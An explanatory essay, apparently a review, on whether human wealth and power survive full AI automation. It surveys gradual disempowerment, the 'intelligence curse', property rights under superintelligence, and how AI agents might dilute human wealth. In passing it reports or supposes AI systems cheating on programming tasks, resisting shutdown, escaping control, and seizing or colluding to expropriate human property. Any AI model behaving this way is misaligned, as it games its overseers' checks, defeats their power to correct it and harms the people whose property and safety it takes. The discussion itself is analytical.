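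States have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research which suggests that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Automated security forces would remove that check, and good enough surveillance could let a state stop a protest before it formed. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what to legislate, how to draft it and what existing law means.

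The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so one that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. That limit disappears once machines can write, select and pass on culture among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm, but it has lasted partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

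Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not hold a failing one in check, because influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising to win laws and attitudes that let them replace more. Fixing a weakness in one institution can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people keep their spending power, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

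Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can remove rulers by voting or threatening revolt. In a *rentier state*, where most revenue comes from selling a natural resource, the first reason is weak, so rulers gain little from better schools. Such countries often suffer from the *resource curse*, in which the population is poor even though the country is rich in resources. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" wherever AI becomes the main source of revenue. They think it would be worse than the resource curse, because AI does not run out and can replace both the workers who extract the oil and the soldiers who guard it.

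Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to rely that heavily on AI companies, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. They do not think the curse is inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its people prospered. Oman's autocrat built broad public services with roughly the same resource revenue per head that Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept for themselves. Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions and build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

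Almost none of this requires AI systems to own anything. Drago and Laine expect humans to control the most powerful companies, at least for a while. Even if humans owned 100% of all wealth, including every robot, a government with automated factories and an automated army would have little reason to educate people without capital. If humans instead owned 1% of all wealth but did work that nobody could replace, they could go on strike. The incentives therefore depend mainly on whether humans work.

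Taxes are the main exception. Once wages have disappeared, a government has to raise its revenue from capital income. If AIs own 99% of the capital and pay tax at the same rate as humans, they supply about 99% of that revenue. The government would then have good reason to worry about what those AIs want, and more reason as the human share fell.

Defenders of absolute holdings can answer the point about customers fairly easily, because a firm will sell to anyone who can pay enough to make the sale profitable. If human wealth is 250 times today's and AI wealth is about 25,000 times today's, human demand will still support many bakeries, just as people who live on dividends can buy bread now. This again assumes that prices don't rise faster than human wealth.

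The point about governments is harder to answer. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, because pensioners vote, but this is weak evidence about a country where nobody works. Pensioners vote alongside workers whom no government can ignore, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become politically easier in one respect, if democracy lasts. A government would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage effort, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

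*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether societies could deal with these problems as they appear. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is visible, it may be too late to resist, whereas a slow decline should leave time to react. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the institutions that ought to react are losing their reason to. On that view, time helps only if people use it while governments still need them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human power erodes. A political backlash or a collapse in investment could interrupt that progress, and the early stages of disempowerment might well provoke one or the other.

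### Power to produce and power to destroy

Trammell and Patel discuss a theory of why democracy spread, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, industrialisation gave "real economic power" to a mass of workers who could easily organise, and political power followed. If AI makes those workers unnecessary, they could lose their political power too. One response would be to steer technology so that production always needs human labour. Trammell and Patel consider this hopeless because, if wages keep rising as the economy grows, building a machine that replaces people will eventually be profitable, whatever it costs.

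Trammell and Patel would rather spread the ownership of capital, using steeply progressive taxes. They admit that such taxes would slow growth, and more so in an automated economy than today, because saving would then drive growth directly. If income were all that mattered, the state could own everything and pay everyone the same amount. They think the main reason to keep private property at all is political. A household that receives a monthly payment may be as rich as one that owns the machines that fund it, but only the household that owns the machines can withhold them.

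This argument does depend on the share. Trammell and Patel are writing about rich and poor humans, but the same reasoning applies to humans and AIs. If AIs owned 99% of all machines, dividing the other 1% equally among humans would spread power evenly among them but leave each household with very little to withhold.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful than the gloomier writers. They argue that power can come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and that people might keep the second kind after losing the first. A disgruntled worker who could release a dangerous virus could demand $100,000 a year from the rich. Such blackmail is illegal, but Trammell and Patel regard that as a political fact that societies could change. They imagine a system in which ordinary people hold enough destructive power to demand a say in the laws, though they hope not enough to devastate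 the world. They compare this to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit as a by-product, and when such work declined, the sensible response was to go to the gym.

If they are right, the argument about incentives is incomplete. Kulveit, Drago and Laine move from the claim that nobody needs human work to the claim that nobody has a reason to listen to humans, but the second does not follow if humans can impose serious consequences on anyone who ignores them. An ancient example in *The Intelligence Curse* fits this. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Farmers grew the food in both periods, so the change probably happened because more of them could fight, not because of what they produced.

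Drago and Laine accept that threats can work, and that fear of revolt pushed several Gulf monarchies into building welfare states. But such concessions leave the underlying incentive in place, and a ruler can withdraw them later. AI surveillance could also expose a revolt early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat it. A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, by a member of the team behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Very few people could damage a data centre in orbit, though most could hurt other humans. If the threat did work, a state would have a motive to shrink or confine the population making it.

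The share matters here too, unless attack is very cheap. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and spend a tenth of it on weapons, and each dollar of weapons can destroy $10 worth of property. They could then destroy 1% of the world's wealth. If they owned 50% and spent the same fraction on the same weapons, they could destroy half. Humans with a 1% share could threaten everything only if each dollar of weapons could destroy $1,000 worth of property. An engineered virus may do that much harm per dollar, but it would harm humans.

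Defenders of absolute holdings have a different reason to dislike this route. Assadi argues that humans need neither jobs nor weapons, because AI owners will protect all property for the sake of their own. If Assadi is right, a human capacity for destruction could make matters worse. AI owners who would have left harmless rentiers alone would have good reason to disarm people who kept a virus as a bargaining threat.

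## The view that wealth protects humans by neither measure

Some writers think humans will be protected by their absolute wealth, and others by their share of the world's wealth. Both groups assume that a share certificate or land title will still protect its owner once machines are far more capable than people. A third group rejects that assumption. They argue that if a legal claim cannot restrain a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything, it makes no difference whether the claim covers 1% of the world's wealth or 99%.

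### Ignored, or cared for anyway

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Lermen attributes this idea to Patel, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and, "perhaps", Scott Alexander.

Lermen expects a *misaligned* superintelligence, one with aims its makers did not want, to keep the universe for its own purposes rather than hand it to humans who may later replace it with another system. An *aligned* superintelligence, in his sense, has humanity's interests at heart, and he sees no reason for it to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. On this argument, rich and poor alike lose everything if the superintelligence is misaligned and do equally well if it is aligned.

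Most of the post defends the first case. Lermen writes that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only while some power enforces them. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they could. He argues that a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence would not resign just because the board had a document giving it the right to dismiss him, and that a misaligned superintelligence would ignore the document too. Even an AI that kept to the letter of the law could persuade people to sign away their property. Lermen accepts that many AIs might lose less by respecting one another's property than by fighting, but he doesn't think the arrangement would include humans. Assadi, by contrast, argued on AXRP that robbing humans would alarm every other owner.

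The historical examples are not enough to support Lermen's conclusion. Many rich countries with small armies keep their wealth. Iraq seized Kuwait and its oil in 1990 but lost both within a year because stronger states would not accept the seizure. An imbalance of power makes robbery possible, but third parties often determine whether it happens and whether it lasts. Just as Kuwait needed the United States, humans would need powerful AIs that cared whether humans kept their wealth.

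The argument is weaker in the second case because "aligned" can mean either benevolent towards everybody or obedient to a particular company, government or person. Only a benevolent AI would clearly disregard who owns what.

### AI that follows its instructions

One long reply in the comments, evidently by Alexander, discusses obedient AI. Lermen had put "perhaps" before Alexander's name, and he answers the commenter as that person. Alexander agrees that nobody keeps anything if AI is misaligned. But he thinks that aligning AI with the moral good would be very hard, and that companies have no reason to switch to that goal. They currently write a *specification*, a document setting out how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec.

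Alexander expects future specifications to read like instructions to a good remote worker. The AI should serve its users, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company and defer to a corporate board, which government officials would join once they saw the national security stakes. He doubts that anyone will have time to replace this approach between the first AI that works like a good remote employee and superintelligence. Policymakers would ask their AI systems how to get through the transition safely and receive excellent advice, and the new economy would grow out of the old one, with money still worth something. The people in charge would be rich and want to preserve the existing order, and starting a revolution would be as hard for everyone else as it usually is.

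Alexander says a chief executive who wanted everything for himself would have to either write his ambition into a public document or get the staff who train the models to follow a secret one, probably for months, without anyone reporting it. Alexander thinks either would be hard, and compares the second to a hospital director getting the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes.

One commenter answered that current models cheat at programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their specifications. Alexander conceded that they are not fully aligned, but his claim is about futures in which humans survive because somebody has found a kind of alignment that holds up under pressure. He sees no reason why obedience to a specification should be less likely to hold up than any other kind.

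Lermen replied that the Model Spec is a document for chatbots, mostly about avoiding misuse, and that it says little about how a system able to seize power ought to behave. Training on it may produce good behaviour in familiar situations without giving the model a deep understanding of the text, and even a model that understood it perfectly might not want to follow it once it had a chance to escape. He also thinks that its instruction not to act as enforcers of law or morality contradicts the hope that AI will uphold property rights. This last point is weaker than the others, because a model told not to enforce the law can still be forbidden to steal. But if AIs are not supposed to enforce the law, it is unclear who would stop the ones that steal anyway.

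Other commenters accepted that AI might obey humans but asked which humans it would obey. A company could publish one specification and train its AI on another that favored the company over everyone else. Or its chief executive could quietly keep the power to sign a new version and swap it in at the last moment. One reader brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which one ending leaves an "Oversight Committee" of executives and officials in control of the AIs. The reader had taken this to mean that shareholders no longer mattered, much as industrialists had once displaced the landed gentry. Alexander answered, correctly, that wealth still exists in that ending. But even the richest investors, who can buy almost anything, rank below the committee and keep what they own only as long as it lets them.

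Another commenter described how people might come to own galaxies. In this scenario, the board of the leading company tells its superintelligence to obey the board, takes control of the world, disagrees about what to do with it and divides the universe into regions. A new generation of AIs then obeys each region's owner and stops anyone from interfering with the others. The commenter gave a probability of more than 90% to outcomes in which a superintelligence would not care about property rights, and 1 or 2% to a version in which the board divides the universe among the company's shareholders. Tomas Bjartur, who had criticised the same idea on Twitter, thought even that version odd, because people who had just conspired to take over the world would more naturally split it equally among themselves.

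These percentages are personal guesses, but the discussion favours Lermen on the claim he originally attacked. Very few of the paths anyone described end with today's AI shareholders owning galaxies. In his reply, Alexander defends the more modest claim that ordinary money and law might survive the transition on Earth, and Lermen's two cases do not rule that out.

### What forecasts of human wealth take for granted

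In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts as "basic math" that patient investors end up with nearly everything under the essay's premises. He objects that the essay also assumes, without saying so, that humans survive, remain the main owners of capital and stay in control of their own decisions, and that everyone honours their claims indefinitely and at any scale.

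The premise about decisions is easy to overlook because it can fail without anyone breaking a law. Suppose a woman owns $1 million in shares, and AI systems understand markets, contracts and her own weaknesses far better than she does. She may approve every transaction and still end up with nothing, even though no one expropriated her shares. A trustworthy AI adviser could protect her, but her wealth would then depend on the adviser's conduct as much as on her legal title.

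Ownership of a galaxy would also be harder to enforce than ownership of a house, which neighbours, courts and police can see, because a galaxy is too far away for its owner to inspect or defend. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal to put a superintelligence on every probe sent to another star, to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. An owner on Earth would then keep only what these superintelligences chose to protect. Mowshowitz adds that Trammell and Patel do not treat property as sacred themselves, since they call for heavy taxes on capital, which he regards as the "nice" way of not respecting it.

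He also thinks the forecast has a problem whether or not AIs may own property. They will find it very hard to operate and trade if they may not, but if they may, they will earn the best returns and end up with all the capital, even if they respect what humans own. If human wealth shrinks too slowly for the AIs' liking, he expects them to cooperate in seizing it while respecting one another's property. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who compares trusting in human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

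Mowshowitz does care about absolute wealth, however. When he accepts the premises for the sake of argument, he says he would happily take a thousand times what he has now, and freedom from ageing, while other people owned galaxies. He disagrees with Hanson and Assadi about whether humans could keep their wealth.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, expresses a similar doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to suppose that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and under property law "as commonly understood in 2025". He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control. If abundance came instead, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably. That change could hurt people who own little, but it could also help them, since a society with plenty of everything might decide that everyone is entitled to some of it.

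Thompson also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is already met. It matters because robots that could feed everyone will feed only the people they are told to feed. Mowshowitz makes this point against the investor Garry Tan, who trusts open markets to spread the gains.

The best defence of Patel and Trammell is that their forecast is conditional. They write that the shocks that used to break up fortunes could disappear *if* people use AI to lock in a more stable world. A person can accept that and still think it quite likely that ownership will mean nothing. One commenter under Lermen's post argues that such conditionals are worth working on because, although a good future is unlikely to arrive by default, it would be a pity to reach one without having thought about what to do next. But Patel left the condition out when he shared the essay. He wrote that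 full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality", with the descendants of today's most patient AI investors controlling all the galaxies. Lermen and Mowshowitz were right to object to that version.

### Planning at even odds

None of this shows that wealth is useless. Ownership has always depended on someone with the power to enforce it, or on stronger parties having reasons to leave the owner alone. The difference is that AI systems would be both the enforcers and the stronger parties. People can influence both to some extent. Salib and Goldstein, for instance, expect that giving AIs contract and property rights would do more for peace than giving them only a legal right not to be needlessly harmed. Some people hope instead that sparing humans would take too few of a superintelligence's resources to matter. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*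 argues against this.

Wealth is also useful during the transition, before its outcome is known. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander describes futures in which a few oligarchs own everything as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, he advises having some savings, because people in the first industries that AI disrupts may suffer badly before growth arrives. Modest savings would be enough, since $25,000 invested now would become $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold and shares kept pace. He estimates that people with no savings could stay as well off as they are today if charity and government together redistributed 1% of all wealth.

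Now take someone who thinks there is one chance in two that human property claims will still count. Let q be that probability, V the value of the future for humans if the claims count, and U its value if they don't. U averages over extinction and universal benevolence, and on the view in this section it does not depend on what humans own. Then

expected value = q × V + (1 − q) × U.

Suppose that property has probability q of counting, and that the future is worth U if it doesn't. If it does, the future is worth V₁ when humans are guaranteed a certain amount of wealth and V₂ when they are guaranteed a certain share. The terms in U cancel, so the difference in expected value between the two guarantees is q × (V₁ − V₂). At q = 0.5, the choice matters half as much as it would if property were certain to count, but the better guarantee is still better. Doubt about property is therefore a reason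 to spend less effort on choosing between amount and share, but not a reason to think that the choice has no answer.

Effort spent on improving what property claims provide could instead go into making it more likely that they count at all. Suppose claims count with probability q, and the future is worth V if they do and U if they don't. If q is 50%, V is 100 and U is 0, a guarantee that improves V by 10% adds 5 to the expected value, and so does raising q to 55%. Raising q adds less if many of the futures without property are good. With U at 50, the same increase adds only 2.5, and preventing the catastrophes becomes more important than preserving ownership as such.

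The calculation also assumes that the pursuit of wealth does not change q. Rushing AI development to enrich its shareholders could raise V by 10% and still be a mistake, because with U at 0, a fall in q from 50% to about 45% would cancel the gain. Lermen complains in the comments that the promise of galaxies does this kind of harm by leading people to invest heavily in a technology that he expects to kill them.

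## Whether humans would lose their share without expropriation

Humans own practically everything today. If all owners earned the same return, saved the same fraction of it and gave nothing away, each owner's share of wealth would stay constant. For the human share to be diluted, AI systems must first acquire some property. Then either their property must grow faster than human property, or humans must keep transferring some of theirs to AIs.

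Beren thinks humans would lose their share by default, without expropriation, in an economy with independent AI agents, which trade and keep the proceeds. He is replying to people who expect humans to stay in charge because they will own the capital. He gives five reasons to doubt this, drawing heavily on the decline of landowning aristocracies during the Industrial Revolution.

### New assets and hidden gains

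Before industrialisation, capital mostly meant farmland, which had fairly predictable yields. Factories and railways were riskier but earned far more, and their owners could expand them in ways that farmers could not expand their fields. Industrialists who started with much less soon overtook the landowners. Beren expects AI to create new kinds of assets, perhaps including computing power and AI minds themselves. People who own most of today's capital may be slow to move into them because switching is costly and the new assets are hard to judge.

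People who tried to keep their share of wealth by holding an index fund would miss much of the growth in an upheaval, because most of it comes from new companies that are not yet on the stock market. Even now, nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. The best new companies may not need outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed a little to buy one factory or mine and paid for the rest out of profits.

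Owners of capital also rarely know what it is worth to those who use it. Suppose a woman rents out three identical machines. Three AI agents could earn $110, $130 and $200 a year with a machine, but she can't tell which agent is which. If she charges $110, all three rent and she collects $330. At $130 she would rent out two machines and collect $260, and at $200 she would rent out one and collect $200. So she charges $110, and the agents keep a quarter of the $440 that the machines produce. To collect all of it, she would have to charge each agent exactly what a machine is worth to it, which economists call *perfect price discrimination*. Beren thinks feudal landlords came close, because harvests were predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go. He expects human investors to do much worse in a fast-changing AI economy, and the AIs to invest whatever the humans fail to collect.

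His point about managers knowing more than owners is mostly about control. That advantage lowers the human share only if AI managers divert the profits or the owners can no longer claim them. But Beren warns that humans could remain the nominal owners long after AIs had taken over the practical decisions, so the recorded human share might fall only after humans had lost control.

### A leak of 1%

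His remaining argument is that small losses compound. Suppose humans own everything and lose 1% of what they hold to AIs in each round of investment. Then after n rounds

human share = 0.99^n.

If humans lost 1% of their share of wealth each round, it would halve after about 69 rounds and fall to a tenth after about 229. Beren thinks 1% is far too low, because in his view established owners today probably capture less than half the value that growth creates. If humans lost half their share each round, it would fall below a tenth after four rounds.

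How quickly the human share shrinks depends on how long a round lasts. Beren means an economic "generation", which is shorter when growth is faster. One way to measure it is by the time owners take to reinvest all their wealth once, as old equipment wears out. Trammell and Patel report that the usual rule of thumb was that equipment lost 5 to 10% of its value a year, while one study found that AI chips lose 30%. At 5%, a round lasts about 20 years and the human share takes nearly 1,400 years to halve. At 30%, a round lasts a little over three years and halving takes about 230.

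The decline is slower still if humans lose 1% of their gains rather than 1% of their holdings. Human wealth then grows at 0.99 times the economy's rate, and the human share halves only after the economy has doubled a hundred times. At 3% annual growth, that takes about 2,300 years. Beren's estimate that owners capture less than half of new value is about gains, so a rapid collapse in the human share would require fast growth as well as a large loss.

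He also writes that keeping control of a growing economy is essentially impossible unless the incumbents capture 100% of the value. That is true only if the leak runs one way. AI owners would lose money too. They might pay taxes, rent land from humans or go bankrupt and leave their assets to human creditors. If humans lose a fraction a of their wealth to AIs each round and AIs lose a fraction b of theirs to humans, the human share settles at

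b / (a + b).

If humans and AIs each lose 1% of their wealth to the other each period, humans end up with half of the total. If AIs lose only 0.1%, humans end up with about 9%, and their share goes to zero only if AIs lose nothing to them. Beren expects some wealth to flow back to humans because he thinks that their political power on Earth will outlast their economic power and that welfare states will pass on part of the AI surplus.

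A return flow also limits how far a growth gap can reduce the human share. Suppose that, without the flow, AI-owned wealth would grow 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth. If 1% of AI-owned wealth passes to humans each year, the human share settles at 20% instead of falling toward zero. If the flow were 5%, matching the gap, the share would not fall.

### Saving, spending and closed doors

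Trammell and Patel write about rich and poor humans, but their explanations apply to any two groups of owners. Heavy saving normally pushes down the return on capital. Once full automation stops this from happening, owners who persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, eventually own nearly everything.

AIs might have an advantage over humans in growing their wealth. A human spends money on food and holidays, which produce nothing in an economy that doesn't need her work. An AI's basic living costs are electricity and chips, which it also uses to work. But an AI wouldn't have to be thrifty, and one that chose to spend its fortune on art or pure mathematics could also fall behind.

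In the long run, a group's average saving rate matters less than the saving rate of its thriftiest members, because they come to hold most of the group's wealth. Total AI wealth eventually grows as fast as the wealth of the AIs that save most, and total human wealth as fast as that of the humans who save most. A few human families or trusts that spent almost nothing could therefore maintain the human share by themselves, but they would then own nearly all human wealth.

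Large investors can also earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Many young firms grow fastest while still private. Much of their value lies in secret technology that small investors cannot check, so these firms sell shares to a few large backers who can. Trammell and Patel expect some of this gap in returns to persist after automation, although AI could narrow it by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small savings.

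At present, much of the gain also goes to founders and early employees, which is how people without capital sometimes become rich. Trammell and Patel think this will stop happening once the entrepreneur is an AI that somebody owns as capital. If the AI is independent, the founder's stake goes to the AI itself. The human share of wealth could then fall quickly, even if it would have held up with human-owned AI entrepreneurs.

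Families can also lose their fortunes by spending them. Today a spendthrift's heir can get a job and start again, but Trammell and Patel argue that when wages are negligible, a family can hardly ever recover from one splurge. If each generation has a one-in-ten chance of spending everything, only about 35% of fortunes last ten generations. This spending reduces the human share only if the money ends up with AIs. Families can protect themselves with trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, and Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to become more common. They add that AIs may find it much easier than humans to bind themselves to a policy.

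### Investing better

AI owners might also choose better investments. The usual benchmark is the *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956. An investor who follows it maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. The logarithm measures proportional changes, so a doubling and a halving cancel out.

Suppose an investment either doubles or loses 60% each year, with equal probability. Its average return is 20%, but an investor who puts in everything goes from $100 to $200 after a good year and then to $80 after a bad one. An investor who puts in a third of her wealth each year, and keeps the rest in cash, goes from $100 to $133 and then to about $107. One third is the Kelly fraction in this case. If she put in two-thirds, she would end up back at $100. After fifty good years and fifty bad ones, the Kelly investor has about $2,500, and the investor who put in everything has less than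 a cent. Someone who kept his $100 in cash still has it, but he now holds less than 4% of his and the Kelly investor's combined wealth.

Trammell and Patel cite a general version of this result. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. Over shorter periods, the best policy can be different. In *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) studied an investor who wants to maximise her expected share of the wealth that she and a rival own. If the rival follows the Kelly rule, she should too. If the rival takes slightly more risk than the rule prescribes, she should do the same when she owns over half of the wealth, and take slightly less risk than the rule prescribes when she owns under half. Humans with 99% of all wealth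 would therefore protect their share best by deviating from the Kelly rule in the same direction as the AIs.

The *market selection hypothesis* is the idea that markets shift wealth towards people who understand the world correctly (Blume and Easley, 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*). In a model Blume and Easley published in 1992, a trader who divides her wealth among bets according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth, provided that everyone saves at the same rate and the other traders follow different simple rules.

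Suppose that humans hold 99% of all wealth and AIs hold 1%. In each round, every owner bets all their wealth on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the pot is split in proportion to how much each owner bet on the side that came up. The AIs know the odds and put 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The humans think the coin is fair and put half on each. Each head multiplies the ratio of AI to human wealth by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Over ten typical rounds, with six heads and four tails, the ratio rises by about 22%. At that rate, AI wealth equals human wealth after about 228 rounds.

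Patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, considered *complete markets*, in which people can trade a contract on every possible future event. In these markets, a trader's survival depends on how accurate her beliefs are and how much weight she gives to the future, but not on her taste for risk. In the coin example, the humans' mistake reduces their wealth by about 2% a round relative to the AIs'. They would keep up if the AIs spent about 2% more of their wealth each round than the humans did.

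These results are less secure outside the simplest cases. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets a trader with false beliefs can drive out one with true beliefs, for example by being too optimistic about returns and therefore saving more. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes research in which the Kelly rule keeps its advantage even in incomplete markets, but that research covers how people divide their investments, not how much they save. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, about when a trader's share must shrink to nothing. The case closest to AI is one in which some traders know more than others. Blume and Easley wrote in their survey that there was little to say about this case, and the best result they knew of was one elaborate example in which better-informed traders win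 under some conditions.

Humans don't need to know the odds to keep their share, however. In the coin game, a woman who splits her stake between heads and tails in the same proportions as the whole pot gets back exactly what she put in, whichever side comes up. An index fund does the same. Paying for advice would also work. Laine's argument for a static society, as *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises it, assumes that everyone will have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return. Superior AI judgement therefore threatens the human share mainly if humans cannot buy the whole market or cannot trust their advisers, which is why Beren's doubts about indexing matter.

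### Whether AIs would have anything to invest

None of these advantages helps an AI that has no money. In a January 2025 comment on Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Lukas Finnveden asked where the money would come from. Some humans might give AIs a lot of money, but he doubted that they would give away a large part of the world's wealth. A government could pay AIs a basic income, but it would have to limit how many AIs were created, or someone could bankrupt it by making copies. The government would then be deciding which AIs became rich.

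Finnveden expected competition to push AI wages down to what an AI costs to run. If developers can build AIs that do what their users want, most people will use those and won't pay extra for independent ones. Even if developers can't, they can make enormous numbers of AIs with very different motives, and some of them will work for their running costs alone. Humans would eventually earn next to nothing from work too, but they would start with all the wealth.

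Barnett replied that independent AIs might come to exist in several ways. Developers could try to make an AI obedient and narrowly fail. An AI loyal to a billionaire might carry on after his death, following what it took to be his wishes and resisting anyone who tried to shut it down. Some people might also create independent AIs on purpose, much as parents want children with lives of their own. For how these AIs might support themselves, he pointed to freed slaves, most of whom received no property and had to live on wages. He saw nothing inherently wrong with AIs earning only enough to keep running, but thought they might earn more for a while, because labour is scarce today relative to capital. If GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could own itself and sell its work, he suggested, it might earn $20 a month, enough to pay for its hosting and perhaps have something left over. AI wages would fall to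 running costs if new AIs were much cheaper to make than ordinary capital. He found this plausible but not overwhelmingly so, and added that regulation might keep AIs scarce and their wages high indefinitely.

Finnveden's argument about wages is the stronger one. In the example of the three machines, the agents kept a quarter of the value because only one of them could earn $200. If anyone could copy that agent, the copies would bid against one another until the rent reached $200, leaving them nothing. An AI could prevent this if it had the legal right to control copies of itself, though a rival developer might still train something almost as good. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* goes further and postulates that a human would benefit as much from an AI competing to sell its services to humans as from owning one, as long as humans own all the capital.

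But that condition has to last. Low wages stop AIs from saving out of their earnings, but not from reinvesting the returns on capital they already have. Barnett's example of the dead billionaire shows how an AI could get capital without earning a wage. A trust might hold the billionaire's estate and an AI might run it. If no human could take the money out, the AI would effectively own it. Even a small initial stake would be enough for humans to lose their share if the growth gap lasted.

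Humans could also refuse to let AIs own anything. Companies have a commercial reason to oppose AI property rights, because an AI that can demand wages costs more than one that can't. Beren agrees that building fully independent agents would bring little direct profit, and he proposes preventing AIs that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. But he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or the gradual spread of autonomy, and thinks their escape from human control is probably inevitable in the long run. Assadi would grant AIs property rights, partly because, as he argued on AXRP, companies would have more reason to align AIs that could demand wages.

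A refusal to recognise AI owners' property would have to hold nearly everywhere. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about taxes on capital. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and starts sending all new investment to one of them, at a 5% return she needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At a 100% return, she needs no more than a year. AI owners could move their capital just as quickly to a single country that recognised their property.

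### Paying for human work

People may keep wanting some things from other people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by Trammell, calls these "human-intrinsic" goods. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but concertgoers pay partly to hear a human. If most spending went to such goods, workers could keep a large share of income even after machines could do everything.

Trammell shows that even a weak taste for them could be enough. In his example a person's satisfaction is

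10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods she consumes and L is the quantity of human work. Machines can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. But machine-made goods become plentiful while human work stays scarce, so the tenth car is worth very little to her and the first concert is still worth as much as ever. With L fixed at 1, labour receives about 9% of spending when K is 1, about 52% when K is 5 and about 99% when K is 10.

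Trammell nevertheless thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero. Natural resources stay scarce, as human work does, and mining already makes up 1.2% of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. In wars, lawsuits and advertising, each side wants to outspend the other, so demand for machines may never run out. People's time is also limited, so if machines offer something far more enjoyable than a concert, people may not want to spend an evening at the concert even if it is free. Similarly, Trammell argues that rich people who prefer driverless taxis would not take a taxi with a human driver even if it were free.

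Trammell puts most weight on the invention of new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of the American soda market in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because competitors developed hundreds of alternatives. Trammell grants that human chess players still draw bigger audiences than chess programs, and that nobody may ever prefer robot football. He concludes that people's preference for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it.

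The effect of human-intrinsic goods on the human share of wealth also depends on who buys them. When one human buys a ticket to hear another perform, total human wealth stays the same. If humans spend 5% of their wealth each year and three-fifths of that goes to other humans, only 2% of their wealth leaves the group. Human-intrinsic goods can therefore slow the loss of human wealth, but to close a growth gap they would have to bring in money from AI owners, and nobody knows whether AIs would pay for goods such as a human violinist's performance.

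### What happened to Britain's landowners

In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett calls the aristocracy the chief example of a group that lost relative power through economic growth. Britain is a good test of the comparison because the change there was mostly peaceful and landowners began with nearly every advantage. As late as 1873, an official survey found that about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land.

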